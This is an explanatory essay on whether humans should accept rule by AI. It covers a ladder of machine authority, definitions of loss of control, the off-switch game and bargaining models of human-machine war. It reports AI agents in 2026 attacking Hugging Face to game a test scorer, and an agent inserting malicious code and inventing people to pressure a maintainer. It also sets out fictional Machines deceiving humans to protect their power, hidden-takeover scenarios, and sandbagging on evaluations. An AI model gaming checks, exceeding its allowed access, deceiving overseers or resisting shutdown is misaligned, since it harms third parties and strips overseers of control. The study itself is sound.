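# Human-machine conflict and government by machines: whether humans should accept being ruled by AI

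## What it would mean for machines to govern

Under machine government, AI systems rather than humans would make the binding political decisions, such as what the law forbids, how much tax people pay, and when the police or the army may use force. No country has such a government, but writers have discussed the idea since the nineteenth century, usually as part of a larger worry that machines might one day surpass the people who build them. If that happened, humans and machines might fight, strike a bargain, or settle into an arrangement in which machines direct human lives. People would have to decide whether to accept that arrangement while they still had a choice. The question became a public dispute in November 2026. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported that Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, had rejected a gradual handover of control to AI. Yeni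 Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* reported that Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had denied that it favoured ceding human authority to superintelligent systems.

### A ladder of machine authority

"Being ruled by AI" covers arrangements that have little in common. One way to sort them is by what humans would have to do to get a different result. Suppose a city council must pass a budget every year and gives an AI system a little more authority each time.

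1. Advice. The system forecasts tax receipts and drafts several budgets. Councillors pick one or write their own, and nothing takes effect until they vote.
2. Carrying out a task. The council fixes the total and the priorities, say that every library stays open and road repairs get a tenth more than last year. The system works out the thousands of individual lines, places the contracts and pays the suppliers.
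3. Decisions a human can override. The system sets the whole budget, priorities included, and it takes effect on a fixed date unless the council votes to change it.
4. Government that people can dismiss. The council has lost its veto. The system settles the budget along with the city's other affairs, and at the next election voters may keep it, choose a rival system or go back to human councillors.
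5. Government that people cannot dismiss. The system sets the budget, and no vote, court or strike can remove it.

The steps between these differ in size. Moving from advice to execution mostly changes who does the work. If the system's budget stands unless someone objects, it will often take effect without any human action, because councillors are busy and budgets are long. Abolishing the veto takes people out of individual decisions. They can still pass judgment on the ruler's whole record, roughly as voters do with a human government now, until the last step removes that power too.

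Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, draws the line low on this ladder. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduced, he distinguished automating specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, from turning over governance, which he called a terrible idea. That distinction doesn't settle the cases in between, such as a budget that takes effect unless councillors object. A person who talks of ceding "some decisions" to AI could mean that arrangement or one much higher on the ladder.

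The legal form of an arrangement can also mislead, because what matters is whether authority is revocable, meaning that those subject to it can take it back in practice. Suppose the council keeps its right to override, but after ten years of machine-made budgets the finance department has shrunk from sixty people to four. Nobody left can write a budget in the time allowed, and every supplier's contract runs through the system. The council can still reject the system's budget, but it would then have none. The city is close to having a ruler it cannot dismiss, though no rule has changed. A system could also be legally appointed permanently yet be revocable in practice, because the city's electrician can switch off the server it runs on.

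### Takeover, handover and successionism

Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Machines could govern without it, since a city could put a mediocre program in charge of its budget. Superintelligence strengthens the case for trusting a machine's judgement but makes that judgement harder to check, because people would struggle to follow the reasoning. They would also struggle to outmanoeuvre the system if they came to regret giving it power.

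Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims and conduct match what its makers, or the people it affects, want. These two groups can want different things. A budget system that does exactly what the mayor who bought it wants may underfund the districts that voted against him. Whether an aligned machine would govern well therefore depends partly on whose wishes it is aligned with.

Machines might come to power through a takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive power against human wishes, or a handover, in which humans deliberately transfer governing power to AI systems in the belief that this serves human interests. Successionism is the view that machines should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the cost of human interests.

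The distinction between handover and successionism comes from an October 2026 post by Scott Alexander on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Successionists, as he describes them, want AIs to take over, "killing humans or steamrolling over their interests". People who favour a handover put human interests first and think that aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests well; he sketches five designs for this. Alexander finds the handover position plausible and was objecting to critics who, he felt, had lumped him in with the successionists, though he concedes that the essays he had in mind do make the distinction.

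The three differ in how and why an AI system comes to control the city's budget, water and police. If the system locked the councillors out of the accounts and would not let them back in, that is a takeover. If the last four councils ran the city into debt, a trial year with the system went well, and residents voted two to one to give it the powers permanently, that is a handover. The deciding vote might instead have come from a councillor who expected residents to end up poorer but thought a greater mind deserved the city more than they did. She is a successionist, and what she voted for is not a handover in the sense used here, because human interests were not her reason. The next year's accounts might look the same in all three cases.

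Takeover and handover are events, while successionism is an opinion about who ought to rule, and none of the three determines how people fare afterwards. If a system seized the budget against the residents' wishes, that would be a takeover even if it then ran the budget superbly. A handover can go badly because it is defined by what people believed when they agreed to it, and those beliefs may have been false. Alexander is right that hoping humans will flourish under machines differs from wanting humans out of the way, and critics who confuse the two misdescribe their opponents. But residents who hand power to a misaligned system that they cannot dismiss may end up in the same position that a successionist would have chosen for them.

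### Earlier versions of the idea

In June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" and written by Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist. The letter applied the reasoning of Darwin's *Origin of Species*, published four years earlier, to machinery. Butler traced a line of descent from the lever to the Great Eastern, a giant steamship, and suggested that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals, because people keep and improve the machines that serve them best. He argued that people are thereby breeding their own successors, and that in time man will be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

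Butler thought that people would probably be better off domesticated by machines than they were in his day. Machines would need humans to build, feed and repair them, so they would treat humans as a sensible farmer treats his livestock. He recognized that this would hold only until machines could reproduce without human help, which he considered a very remote prospect. Yet he ended by calling for immediate "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. If people found this impossible, he added, that would prove that their servitude had already begun.

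It is hard to say how much of this he meant seriously. A footnote in the letter treats the knob at the bottom of a tobacco pipe as a vestigial organ, and one of the letter's reassurances is the doubtful claim that humans have made animals happier by eating meat. Still, the argument from dependence deserves to be taken seriously. Powerful machines that depended on people might treat them well without being fond of them, but would lose that reason to do so if the dependence ended.

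Butler developed the letter into part of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), set in an imaginary country that had destroyed its advanced machinery for fear of what the machines would become. In a preface, he recalled enlarging the letter for another paper in 1865 and drawing some of the book's pages from a second article in the *Press*.

Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, invoked the novel in a BBC radio talk nearly eighty years later. Most of the talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), was about how a machine might learn. A schoolmaster would teach it through games such as chess, using two keys that stood for pleasure and pain, and the machine would consult an index of its past choices and their results. Turing turned to the consequences only in the last lines. He said that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip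 our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should therefore expect the machines to take control "at some stage", as in *Erewhon*.

Turing gave reasons to expect machines to become cleverer than people, but none for concluding that they would therefore be in charge. He also didn't say whether they would seize control or be given it, or whether anyone should mind. His one practical remark was that intellectuals would oppose such machines for fear of losing their jobs, but would probably be mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines.

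A year earlier, Isaac Asimov had described what machine control might look like to the people living under it. "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), is set on a future Earth divided into four regions. Each has a Machine, a vast computer that works out what every mine, farm and factory should produce. War and famine are over. Executives are not formally required to follow the Machines' advice. One of the officials nominally in charge says of his Machine, "We do what it says", then immediately calls it a mere convenience that his people could manage without. Another admits that his job is largely a sinecure.

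Then small things go wrong. A steel company produces twenty thousand tons too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, and a mercury mine in Spain falters. Stephen Byerley, the world's Co-ordinator, cannot get the Machines checked, because no human understands them. They were developed over ten rounds of design, in which each computer helped to produce a more complicated one. Byerley suspects the Society for Humanity, a circle of powerful men who resent taking orders from a computer, of ignoring the Machines' advice on purpose, and he plans to outlaw it.

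Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells him that this kind of disobedience cannot work. Whenever an executive departs from the Machine's advice, the Machine uses the departure as data and adjusts its next answer to cancel it. Suppose, for example, that a manager always makes 5 per cent more than the Machine recommends, and that the right output is 100 tons. The Machine recommends 95.2 tons, and the manager adds his 5 per cent and makes 100, believing that he has defied it.

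Calvin thinks the Machines are making the mistakes deliberately. They must not let humanity come to harm, and their own destruction would harm humanity, so they are easing their opponents out of positions of influence. One has lost his factory and another his post on the canal, though neither has suffered badly. The Machines also conceal what they are doing. When Byerley asked one of them to explain the discrepancy in the steel figures, it answered, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin takes this to mean that people would be unhappier if they knew how little they now decide.

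Asimov's Machines have the lowest rank in law but the most power in practice, though nobody voted for that. People came to rely on the Machines' advice because it was good, and the Machines gained power through that reliance and by quietly protecting their own position, so the case fits neither takeover nor handover cleanly. It is fiction, and even within the story Calvin is guessing, as Byerley protests. The story also avoids the hardest problem, because a built-in law guarantees the Machines' good intentions. Without that guarantee, Byerley could not tell whether the Machines were working for humanity or against it, because in either case he would see small anomalies that always hurt the Machines' critics and a refusal to explain them.

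### Conflict, desirability and permanence

Butler's letter mixes three questions that people still often confuse: whether humans and machines are likely to fight, whether machine rule would be good for humans, and whether it would last.

The likelihood of conflict depends on what each side could gain by fighting and whether either could trust the other to keep a bargain. It cannot be inferred from how well the machines would govern. People may resist a ruler under whom they would prosper, as the Society for Humanity does, or submit to a bad one because resistance looks hopeless.

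Whether machine rule is desirable depends on what people would gain from it and what they would lose by no longer deciding for themselves, and peace alone does not settle the question. By the end of the story, Byerley more or less accepts Calvin's account of the facts, but he still calls the situation horrible, while she calls it perhaps wonderful. She also admits that the Machines may be leading humanity towards a caste-ridden society, if humanity's ultimate good requires it.

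A good arrangement might not last, because whatever made it good can change. Butler's machines treat people kindly for as long as they need people to build and mend them. A person could therefore expect no war, believe the first decades of machine rule would be better than any human government so far, and still refuse it for fear of what it would become once nobody could take the power back.

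## What loss of control means and what the evidence shows

People who can no longer direct, correct or stop a machine cannot take power back from it. If its actions also matter greatly to them, they have lost control of it. Official bodies and researchers broadly agree on this, but disagree about how bad things must get before they call it "loss of control".

### Where definitions draw the line

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a large expert assessment of the risks of AI, sets a high threshold for loss of control. As quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), its definition requires that one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), referred only to there being "no clear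 path" back. If a system had copied itself onto thousands of servers that also run hospitals and banks, people would still have a path back, because they could shut down every server, but they might not be willing to lose those services. The 2026 wording clearly covers this case.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower threshold for loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the Code as covering risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". If a model ignored one shutdown command in ten, its operators could not reliably shut it down. The European definition would then apply, even though the model would be far from operating outside everyone's control.

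Others treat loss of control as a matter of degree. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, grades warnings from 0 to 5. The paper counts even a chatbot that gets round a guardrail as technically a case of loss of control. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the incidents that leading AI developers should identify and report, although *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition clear enough to act on.

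Under both the 2026 wording and the European one, humans can lose control without the machine gaining anything. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that disruption alone can cause this. If faulty AI systems brought down a country's payments and power grid in the same week, neither people nor the AI systems would be in charge. A takeover is therefore only one of the ways people can lose control.

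People can also lose control without any system disobeying them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates scenarios in which people passively cede control from those in which AI systems actively undermine it. The city council whose finance department shrank to four people ceded control passively, which is a small example of what writers call gradual disempowerment. The main reason to expect the active kind, in which a system evades its operators, is an argument about goals.

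### Why a capable system might seek power

The argument that humans could lose control of AI starts with the fact that developers build systems that pursue goals. They do so because a system that can work towards a result for days is worth more than one that answers single questions. Whatever its goal, a system is more likely to reach it with more money, computing power and access, and cannot pursue it after being shut down. Training does not guarantee that the system pursues the goal its developers intended. A sufficiently capable system could therefore end up with an unintended goal and a reason to stop anyone from correcting it.

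The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI system may have a reason to resist being shut down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains that self-preservation is an instrumental goal, one that is useful as a step towards something else. It borrows co-author Stuart Russell's example that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The robot may be indifferent to its own survival and still have a reason to keep people away from the switch.

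Each premise can be disputed. A chess program pursues a win, in a sense, but it does not try to stop anyone from switching it off, because its calculations cover only the board. The argument applies only to systems that can represent their own situation and act on it.

The coffee example shows that a machine can have a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody programs one in, which some critics deny, but it does not show how strong that reason is. A robot with ten minutes to fetch one cup gains almost nothing by buying the café, and it could easily fail to deliver the coffee if it tried. A system told to keep a city solvent indefinitely has much more to gain from reserves, influence and a guarantee that nobody will replace it.

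Most of the disagreement is probably over the premise about training. Training rewards behaviour, and systems with different goals can behave the same way throughout testing. A budget system that had learned to serve residents and one that had learned to please councillors would score alike until the two aims required different decisions. An optimist can accept this and still expect developers to catch the difference in time, while a pessimist expects the most capable systems to be the hardest to test.

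The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* described expert opinion on loss of control as ranging from implausible to likely. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on the science of alignment at Anthropic, is near the worried end of that range. A New York Times opinion essay that Infobae published in Spanish translation quotes him as saying there is a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade.

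### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the dispute about shutdown as a simple mathematical game. A robot considering an action can take it without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either allow it or press the off switch. The robot aims to do what is good for the human, but it is unsure whether the action is good.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting alone yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot defers to a human who never errs, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks.

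If the human errs at rate *e*, blocking good actions and allowing bad ones equally often, deferring yields 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e*, or 6 − 10*e*. At a 10 per cent error rate that is 5, still well above the 2 from acting alone. At 40 per cent it is 2, and at higher error rates the robot does better by acting alone.

The break-even point moves as the robot becomes surer of itself:

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Human error rate above which acting alone is better |
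|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In this example, where the possible gain and loss are equal, the break-even rate always equals the robot's own chance of being wrong. The robot does best to defer to people who judge better than it does and override those who judge worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the child to be able to switch the car off.

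A machine that judges better than its overseers is in the car's position, even if it isn't hostile. Asimov's Machines reasoned in much the same way when they eased their opponents out of office for humanity's sake. This is a problem for anyone who would give a machine power because it judges better than people do. If it does, and it calculates as the robot does, its better judgement is also a reason for it not to let people take the power back. An overconfident machine would behave the same way, even though its judgement was no better than theirs.

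The fixed error rate gives a more pessimistic result than the original model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human errs mainly when little is at stake. The human allows an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic human. If β is 5, the human wrongly blocks an action worth 10 about 12 per cent of the time and one worth 1 about 45 per cent of the time. Overseers who often get small decisions wrong could still be worth deferring to if they reliably recognize disasters.

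For a robot whose uncertainty follows a normal curve, the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here σ² is the robot's uncertainty about the value of the action, and E[π′] measures how sharply the human's permission responds to the true value. The size of the gain or loss the robot expects from the action is |μ|, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules its best guess. Greater uncertainty gives the robot more reason to defer, if the human is more likely to allow good actions than bad ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

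Developers cannot solve the problem by making a machine as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also assume that the robot learns only from the human's decision. A robot with another source of information might disable the off switch first, learn what it needed to know, and then decide.

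A larger limitation is that the game assumes the robot's goal is the human's good. If an action is instead worth +10 to the machine whatever it does to people, acting alone yields 10, while deferring to a human who allows the action 60 per cent of the time yields 6 on average. The human's veto gives this machine no information it can use, so it has no reason to defer. The game helps to explain how an aligned machine might stay correctable, but it gives no grounds for expecting the same of a misaligned one.

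### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their ability to exploit software flaws. OpenAI let in outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

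The investigators concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many agents had tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way. The investigators had AI systems classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 66 in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure more broadly, and 21 in helping other agents or the group. The categories overlapped, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail. The agents were also mistaken, because OpenAI was not running the check they were trying to defeat.

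Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some expressed ethical doubts, but this rarely changed what they did. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said in the essay that Infobae carried that the model definitely knew it was not supposed to hack Hugging Face. This supports the premise about training, because the agents could tell what people wanted but did not reliably act on it.

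Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a smaller case in its own work. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took nineteen unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the runs, took seventeen of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

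According to AISI, the agent was trying to complete its assigned task. In some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but AISI also saw such behaviour when the agent had everything it needed. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and it had not told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The phrase suggests that the agent was carrying out a request in a way the requester never intended, rather than rebelling.

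Neither case looks like an attempt to rule anyone. The July agents collected access partly because it might be useful later, as the power-seeking argument predicts. But agents also repeatedly risked their own runs, and some apparently ended them early, to gain information that would help others cheat. A simple version of the argument would not predict this, because it expects agents to preserve themselves. One agent reasoned that its own prospects were already close to worthless, so sacrifice was rational. These agents valued staying in operation as a means to a good score, and gave it up when it no longer served that end. Most of their deception targeted the automatic scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from humans.

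That evidence has gaps. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Their inquiry stopped at 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents continued to compromise its own systems after that date. The essay in Infobae describes a second team's evidence that another group of OpenAI agents had been colluding to cheat since May, which makes the July events harder to dismiss as isolated.

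Whether OpenAI "lost control" depends on the definition. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that it did. That is fair by the European definition, since the company could not reliably direct its agents for several days. The incident does not meet the 2026 report's definition, because regaining control was not impossible or, as far as anyone has shown, extremely costly. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, and OpenAI later deactivated the main model involved.

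Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, draws a more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *the hugging face attack surprised me*. She writes that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She imagines agents keeping a hidden operation running inside an AI company, weakening the systems meant to detect it, and drawing in each newer model. The company would hand over more of its work to the agents, and governments and armies would come to depend on its products. She thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step, the hidden operation, within six months.

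Her estimate is a judgement about a trend, and it assumes another jump as large as the last. She acknowledges that the July agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to plan for the long term. A commenter on her essay suggested a simpler reading, that the system was trying hard to finish its task and found communication and concealment useful. This is close to the power-seeking argument, which doesn't assume that machines want power for its own sake. The July agents' goal was to pass a test, so it was limited in time. The two readings differ on whether future agents will have goals so long-term and open-ended that lasting control becomes useful too.

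### What sceptics say about the framing

Some critics think the idea of an AI takeover comes entirely from films. An essay in the magazine Persuasion, written against a proposed treaty to ban superintelligence, calls the machine uprising a persistent trope of science fiction. It rejects the idea that AI systems will spontaneously develop their own goals, let alone decide that humanity is a nuisance. It also denies that intelligence is a single quantity on which machines could overtake people, and predicts that self-improvement will level off as other processes do.

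The sceptics could add that animals compete for rank because their ancestors left more offspring by doing so, whereas AI systems have no such ancestry. If developers select for usefulness, as Butler thought, they should get increasingly obliging machines, and a desire to dominate would be surprising in them. The July investigators' findings on motive fit this argument well, since the hundreds of agents they watched used their extraordinary freedom of action to try to cheat in an exam.

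But the argument does not depend on a desire to dominate. Nobody gave the July agents the goal of attacking Hugging Face, and they did not develop a grudge against it. They attacked because it looked like a way to get a better score. Selection for usefulness can make this worse, since a system that gives up at the first obstacle is less useful than one that keeps looking for a way around it. The objection does apply to people who describe the agents as rebels, and it is a good reason to ask what an agent was trying to achieve before calling its conduct a bid for power.

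Persuasion also argues that AI systems are easier to understand than older software, because users can read a chatbot's deliberations as it works. Much of the July agents' reasoning was written out, but the investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to give much of the reading to AI systems whose judgement they found unreliable. Readable records are of limited use for control if nobody can get through them in time.

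Another objection is that authority is spread over many institutions, while the word "control" suggests a single thing that humanity holds now and machines might take over. A hospital that wants an AI system to prescribe drugs must satisfy regulators, insurers, its own doctors and possibly a court. That takes years, and at each stage somebody can refuse, set limits or withdraw permission. Even a brilliant system needs an account, a budget and a legal right to act. On this view, the sensible questions are about licences and liability, and talk of losing control distracts from them. The events of 2026 give the objection some support, because a maintainer rejected the malicious code and Hugging Face revoked the agents' access.

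However, slow adoption protects people only from systems that act only with permission. Hugging Face had not adopted OpenAI's agents, yet the agents went from their first serious breach to wide access within about a day. In AISI's case the institutions held, but AISI judged that in several instances the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Slow institutions also offer little protection inside the companies that build these systems, where agents can act before any regulator, insurer or customer has had a say.

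## Whether humans and machines would go to war

People could lose control of a machine without fighting it. A war requires two sides that have conflicting aims, can hurt each other, and fail to reach a deal. That failure needs an explanation, because war destroys things the two sides could have shared.

### Why most disputes end in a bargain

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational leaders ever fight, given that every war harms both sides. In his model, two sides dispute a prize worth 1, which for humans and machines might be control of the world's electricity and computing power. If they fight, humans win all of it with probability p, and the machine wins all of it with probability 1 − p. Fighting also reduces the humans' payoff by c_H and the machine's by c_M, whoever wins.

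War is therefore worth p − c_H to humans on average, and they prefer any settlement that gives them more than that. The machine expects 1 − p − c_M from war, so it prefers any settlement that leaves humans with less than p + c_M. Any settlement that gives humans a share between p − c_H and p + c_M is better for both sides than war. The width of this bargaining range is c_H + c_M, the combined cost of the war.

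Suppose humans would win a war with probability 0.6, and that by fighting, humans would lose 0.15 of the value at stake and the machine would lose 0.1. Any settlement that gives humans a share between 0.45 and 0.70 is then better for both sides than war. If they settle on 0.6, humans are on average 0.15 better off than if they had fought, and the machine is 0.1 better off.

This range exists even when humans and machines have conflicting aims. A machine that wanted electricity for some purpose people find worthless would still do better with a certain 0.4 than with a war worth 0.3. If the humans' chance of winning fell to 0.2, the range would run from 0.05 to 0.30, so weaker humans could still get a deal, though a worse one. However, the costs are measured relative to the value of the prize, so a machine that cared enormously about winning and hardly at all about damage would have a c_M close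 to zero.

Fearon assumes that the odds of victory have some true value, that neither side enjoys gambling, and that the sides can divide the prize. An off switch seems to break the last assumption, since people either can use it or can't. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that two sides can settle even an indivisible dispute without the losses of war by drawing lots, with each side's chance of winning the same as it would be in a war. In the example, humans would draw one of ten tickets, six of which would let them keep the switch. But the real obstacle is enforcing the result, because the loser would have no reason to respect the draw.

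### How a bargain fails

False beliefs can leave no settlement that both sides would accept. Suppose humans put their chance of winning at 0.8, while the machine puts it at 0.4. If war would bring losses of 0.15 to humans and 0.1 to the machine, humans demand a share of at least 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65, and the machine offers at most 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Agreement is impossible whenever the gap between the two estimates, here 0.4, exceeds the combined losses from war, here 0.25.

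The two sides could share information about their strength, but each has a reason to exaggerate, and real proof can put the side that gives it at a disadvantage. Fearon recounts that Russia underestimated Japan's army before the two countries went to war in 1904. Japan could not correct the mistake by announcing how good its forces were, because Russia had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. Similarly, if a machine revealed a flaw in a power grid to prove it could shut the grid down, engineers could fix the flaw.

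*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) surveys later work on this problem. When each side has private information about its own strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong side needs a larger share to stay peaceful, and weak sides would also claim to be strong if doing so carried no risk of war.

The two sides can also agree on the odds and still fight because of a commitment problem, which arises when one side will later be able, and tempted, to break a deal. Suppose the prize is worth 1 unit a year for ten years, and whoever wins a war gets the prize for all the remaining years. Each side suffers the losses from war only once. Humans have a 0.6 chance of winning now, but their chance drops to 0.1 after the first year and stays there.

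- If humans fight now, they expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.15 = 5.85.
- If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole prize in year one, worth 1. From year two the machine could expect 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 = 8.0 from a war over the remaining 9, so it would never leave humans more than 1.0. Peace is worth at most 2.0 to them.

Humans therefore strike first, although both sides could have done better. War is worth only 3.9 to the machine, so both sides would prefer a peace that gave humans 6 and the machine 4 over the ten years. The machine could sincerely offer that split today, but humans know that from year two it would gain by breaking its word.

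This can happen even if neither side hates or misunderstands the other. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Germany's leaders ran a serious risk of war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing army, though Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war.

A concession can create the same problem if it makes the other side stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, largely because the Finns feared that Stalin would use the advantage to press for more. Both countries had wanted to avoid the war that followed.

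An advantage to attacking first also narrows the range of peaceful divisions that both sides would accept. If humans would win with probability 0.75 by striking first but only 0.45 if the machine struck first, they would need a share of more than 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60 to hold back. The machine would leave them less than 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, so no peaceful division would hold. Fearon thinks such an advantage rarely causes war by itself, since Europe's leaders had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. But the advantage does leave less room for agreement when something else goes wrong.

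The model can show what would make a war between humans and machines more likely, but not how likely such a war is. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Why war with machines might be harder to avoid

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) argues that both kinds of failure would be worse between humans and AI than between states. He defines war as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict fought for some goal. He considers AI systems whose goals conflict with people's and that can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. He assumes that both sides act rationally, so the danger he describes does not depend on either side making a mistake.

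States can count each other's tanks and remember earlier wars. Goldstein gives several reasons why nobody could judge an AI opponent so well:

- A score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of winning a war.
- The fighting might be over data and networks, where there is little experience to learn from.
- Weapons designed to kill people may do nothing to machines.
- No earlier war between humans and AI exists to learn from.
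- Researchers have little insight into how an AI system will pursue its goals.
- AI systems can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations.
- They may make decisions far faster than people can.

Goldstein acknowledges that uncertainty would not prevent a deal if both sides were unsure in the same way, so he adds reasons to expect disagreement. Humans and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently, and bluffing works better when the truth is hard to establish. Many people may also assume that machines can never be more than obedient tools, and so treat their own victory as certain. With the costs used above, such people would demand a share of at least 0.85, and the machine would agree only if it put their chance of winning at 0.75 or higher. But this overconfidence may fade after incidents such as the Hugging Face attack.

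His argument about commitment seems stronger. The balance of power between states usually changes slowly, but AI could improve fast. Developers can improve models fairly predictably by adding data and computing power. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and AI systems may increasingly help build their successors. If people expect this to continue, they are in the position of the humans in the ten-year example. The evidence on sudden abilities is less persuasive than the rest because it comes from test scores, and Goldstein himself argues that test scores are weak evidence of who would win a war.

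He also points out that humans and machines would be bargaining over sources of power. If people let a system improve itself, they will face a stronger opponent in the next negotiation, and if the system accepts an off switch, it will be the weaker party. Even a partial concession shifts the balance of power, as ceding the Finnish islands would have done.

His last concern is how such a war would be fought once it had begun. Both sides might want to limit it, but neither would want to be the only one holding back. Goldstein illustrates this with a simple game, in which the first number in each pair is the human payoff and the second is the machine's:

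| | Machine fights a total war | Machine limits the war |
|---|---|---|
| Humans fight a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| Humans limit the war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Each side does best by matching the other's choice of limited or total war. If humans think the machine will limit the war with probability q, limiting it themselves is worth 0.4q to them and total war is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q). They should limit the war only if q is above one half.

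Human armies have reached that level of confidence with the help of focal points, solutions so obvious that each side expects the other to choose them. A coastline can mark where an invasion stops, and the line between soldiers and civilians can mark whom armies may attack. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work Goldstein draws on, observed that such limits work best when both sides have something similar to lose. But AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory. Their data centres may also be in human cities, so even an attack only on machines could kill many people.

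Fearon doubts that a few parties would have much trouble with a game like this, since they could talk. Humans and AI systems could exchange detailed proposals in plain language. But talk may fail if each side suspects that the other prefers total war. Baliga and Sjöström describe how a small chance of meeting an aggressor can eventually lead everyone to attack. The parties least reluctant to attack strike as a precaution, which gives slightly more reluctant parties a reason to strike too, and so on. A lack of focal points therefore matters most where trust is already low, and it affects how destructive a war would be more than whether it starts.

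### Testing the remedies

Goldstein proposes four ways to make war less likely: measure AI capabilities better, cap their growth, make AI systems more like humans, and let them take part in democratic politics.

Better measurement would help when the problem is false beliefs. If tests and war games brought both estimates to 0.6, the range from 0.45 to 0.70 would reopen. Better measurement would not help in the ten-year example, where both sides already know the odds, and better forecasts could hasten an attack by showing people how steeply their chances were about to fall. A machine would also have a reason to perform badly on tests if it expected the results to determine how tightly people restricted it.

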